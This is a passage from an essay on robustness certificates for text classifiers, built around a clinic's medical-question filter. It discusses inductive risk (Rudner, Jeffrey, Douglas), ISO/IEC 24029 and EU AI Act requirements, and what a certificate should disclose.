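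An attacker's input can therefore have a certificate of its own. Suppose a patient types "chst pane wen i breeth", and the medical filter fails to recognise this as a medical question. If the software certifies each message as it arrives, it may correctly prove that the filter also labels every near variant as non-medical. Staff who saw "certified" next to the label would be reassured about a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input, and that for now only the absence of a certificate is reliable information to act on.

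They also worry that a guarantee about one kind of change can create false confidence about others, since an attacker need not keep to the alterations the certificate covers. For text, a certificate that covers synonym substitutions does not protect against someone who inserts an extra sentence. Their other worry is that an attacker who can see a certificate learns where no label-changing input exists and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

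Their main fear is "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" leads buyers to neglect other precautions. This is plausible and supported by the history of Viper, but they report no measurements of what buyers of certified models believe. They ask for research on how the way certificates are presented affects expectations.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) is more favourable, arguing that certification has practical value because it ends the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence. It regards robustness to small numerical changes as a minimum requirement for using models safely where security is critical. This is compatible with much of what Cullen and colleagues say, since a system can meet a minimum requirement and still be insecure.

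A perturbation set can serve as a minimum requirement, though, only if the label ought to stay the same for every member. That is reasonable for a photograph in which each pixel changes imperceptibly, but not for the text sets that Wang and colleagues certify, in which "insulting" may replace "thoughtful". A buyer who required this certificate for a sentiment classifier would be requiring the classifier to keep the same label even when a substitution reverses the sentiment.

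### Who should weigh the cost of errors

Philosophers of science have long debated whether experts should consider the consequences of error or leave that to the people who use their results. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This problem is now called inductive risk.

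Richard Jeffrey, who later worked with Carnap on inductive logic, replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The same result may have many uses, and errors may have different consequences in each, so no single threshold could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this answer and thought that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept the hypothesis that it is the right one, so the same problem arises again.

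The medical filter shows what each of them gets right. Suppose the developer is building the perturbation set for the question "Why am I always tired?" and has to decide whether to include the rewording "Does everyone get tired in winter?" The chance that the person wants medical advice is, say, 20%. If missing a medical question is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected costs, counted in false alarms, are

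leave it out: 0.2 × 20 = 4

include it: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

and the developer should include it. If the two errors are equally bad, leaving it out costs 0.2 and including it costs 0.8, so the developer should not. A clinic might have the first set of costs, and a shop whose chatbot mostly answers questions about deliveries might have the second. With the first, the developer should include any rewording with a chance above 1/21, or about 4.8%. With the second, the threshold is 50%.

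Rudner is right that the developer cannot fix the set without using some such costs, even if nobody has written them down, but Jeffrey is right that a developer with two customers should not decide for both. The developer would do better to report the 20%, or to issue separate certificates for a narrow set and a wide one. A single certificate for the wide set would also cover the narrow one, but if the verifier returns "unknown" for the wide set, the shop learns nothing about the narrow set it needs.

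Jeffrey's advice works especially well for the statistical certificates of Ye and colleagues. Someone has to choose the acceptable risk of wrongly certifying an input, and this is exactly the kind of threshold Rudner had in mind. In the earlier example, a risk of 1% required a margin of 0.046 for sampling error. A risk of 0.1% requires

2 × √((ln 1,000 + ln 2) / 10,000) ≈ 0.055

An input that clears the other requirements by 0.050 therefore gets a certificate under the first standard but not under the second. The clinic can apply its own standard if the developer publishes the vote counts and the overlap of the word lists, but it has to accept the developer's standard if the developer publishes only the word "certified".

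But some choices have to be made before there is anything to report. In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that inductive risk also arises inside research, when scientists choose methods and describe their evidence. In one of her cases, studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before there was any probability to report. The annotators who read reworded questions for Casadio and colleagues were in the same position, and they often disagreed as well. The developer then trains the classifier on a particular set, which determines what anyone can later prove about the classifier. Even a complete report would not let the clinic undo these decisions.

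The user should therefore make any decision that the developer can postpone by publishing counts or certifying several sets. If the developer can't postpone a decision, it has to consider the harms to the people affected, preferably by asking them, and say which harms it assumed.

### What standards and the law require

An international standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), already requires some of this to be written down, mainly for the developer's own benefit. Its central notion is the domain, the set of possible inputs to a network, which must be determined by clearly defined attributes. A 2022 draft said only that a domain "needs to be" determined in this way to be of practical use. The published version changed this to "shall be", which marks a requirement in these documents.

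The requirement resembles Carnap's demand for clearly stated rules and has the same limitation. For language, one of the standard's example attributes is maximum sentence length. "All sentences of up to 20 words" is clear but does not specify anything about meaning. According to the standard, meaningful input values are harder to define when individual features have no meaning, as with the thirty numbers that represent a medical question.

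ISO/IEC (2025), a draft of the next part of the series, 24029-3, covers statistical methods and goes further. It requires organisations to document the intended domain of use and their robustness objectives, and to justify the thresholds they choose. For tests of specified perturbations, such as typing errors, they must fix the threshold before the assessment, which would prevent the engineer from choosing a passing mark after seeing the ratings. While the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and repeat the test. The draft recommends, but does not require, a formal description of the perturbations with a justification. It notes that some tests "can provide useful information to users", but its requirements concern what the organisation documents rather than what it tells its customers.

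The European Union's AI Act deals more with customers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, protection against inputs designed to make a model err. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness for which the provider has tested the system. The Act does not mention perturbation sets, but a level of robustness is meaningless without the set it refers to, so a provider who cites a certificate arguably has to describe the set too. The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, such as the clinic, not for its patients.

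Whether a filter for medical questions counts as high-risk depends on its use. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date of these duties for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many systems until as late as December 2027.

### What a certificate would have to disclose

Carnap's demand for clear rules requires a certificate to include the rule that generates the perturbation set. This means naming the edition of the substitution table, or the program, settings and encoder that produced the boxes.

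Three other items are necessary if someone is to judge the set on behalf of the people at risk, and they follow from the premise about responsibility rather than from tolerance. Nobody can say whether a set is fit without knowing its purpose. Nobody can weigh its faults if the developer has found sentences in it that should have a different label and kept quiet about them. And a true certificate may cover almost nothing that people write, as the smallest regions in the experiments showed, so the reader has to know its coverage. A certificate for the medical filter might then contain the following, with invented figures:

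| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generating rule | Boxes around 1,000 queries and their rewordings; program, encoder and settings in an attached file |
| Purpose | To catch requests for medical advice; assumes a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Known bad members | 12 of 400 sampled rewordings no longer ask for advice, for example "Everyone's back hurts sometimes" |
| Coverage | 140 of 1,000 questions that patients typed in March fall inside a certified box |

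A clinic manager with no training in machine learning could use some of this to judge the set. The manager would not understand the attached file, though a consultant could use it to rebuild the boxes. But the manager could easily compare the purpose with the clinic's own. The bad members are even easier to judge, because anyone who reads English can see what has gone wrong with "Everyone's back hurts sometimes" and decide that a false alarm there would do little harm.

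The filter may label most of the other 860 questions correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it. A manager who misunderstood the coverage figure might reject a good filter, or might buy one for its high accuracy and believe that the certificate explains that accuracy. The coverage figure is useful only because the questions come from patients and not from the program that built the boxes.

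No form could prevent every omission. Smith imagines writing a contract for a refrigerator that specifies its temperature, volume and price. The buyer would also want it not to weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles out when the door opens, and nobody thinks of stating the hundreds of conditions like these. The clinic's manager may likewise assume that the filter works for questions in Spanish, or for a message that mentions chest pain in the last line of a complaint about parking, though neither case will appear in the certificate.

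A lay reader may do better to test the filter directly. The developer could provide a page where the manager types questions in the words the clinic's patients use and sees, for each one, the filter's label and whether the question falls inside a certified region. After fifty questions, the manager would know more about the set than they could learn from reading the sixty limits of any box.

Cullen and colleagues want to restrict exactly this access. The conflict is slight for the medical filter, since patients have little reason to disguise their questions. But a spammer could use the page to find wordings that the certificate doesn't cover, so the conflict is serious for a spam filter. Its developer could give the page to the buyer and an independent auditor but not to the public. Carnap's demand for clarity doesn't settle who should see the rules, because he was thinking of colleagues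 in a common inquiry, who gain nothing by evading each other's definitions.

No study appears to have tested whether lay readers judge text certificates better with such information. The nearest evidence that Cullen and colleagues cite comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, where explaining how the protection works can increase people's confidence in it. But a good disclosure should lower the manager's confidence when the set is poor. To test whether it does, a study would have to give people both good and bad certificates.
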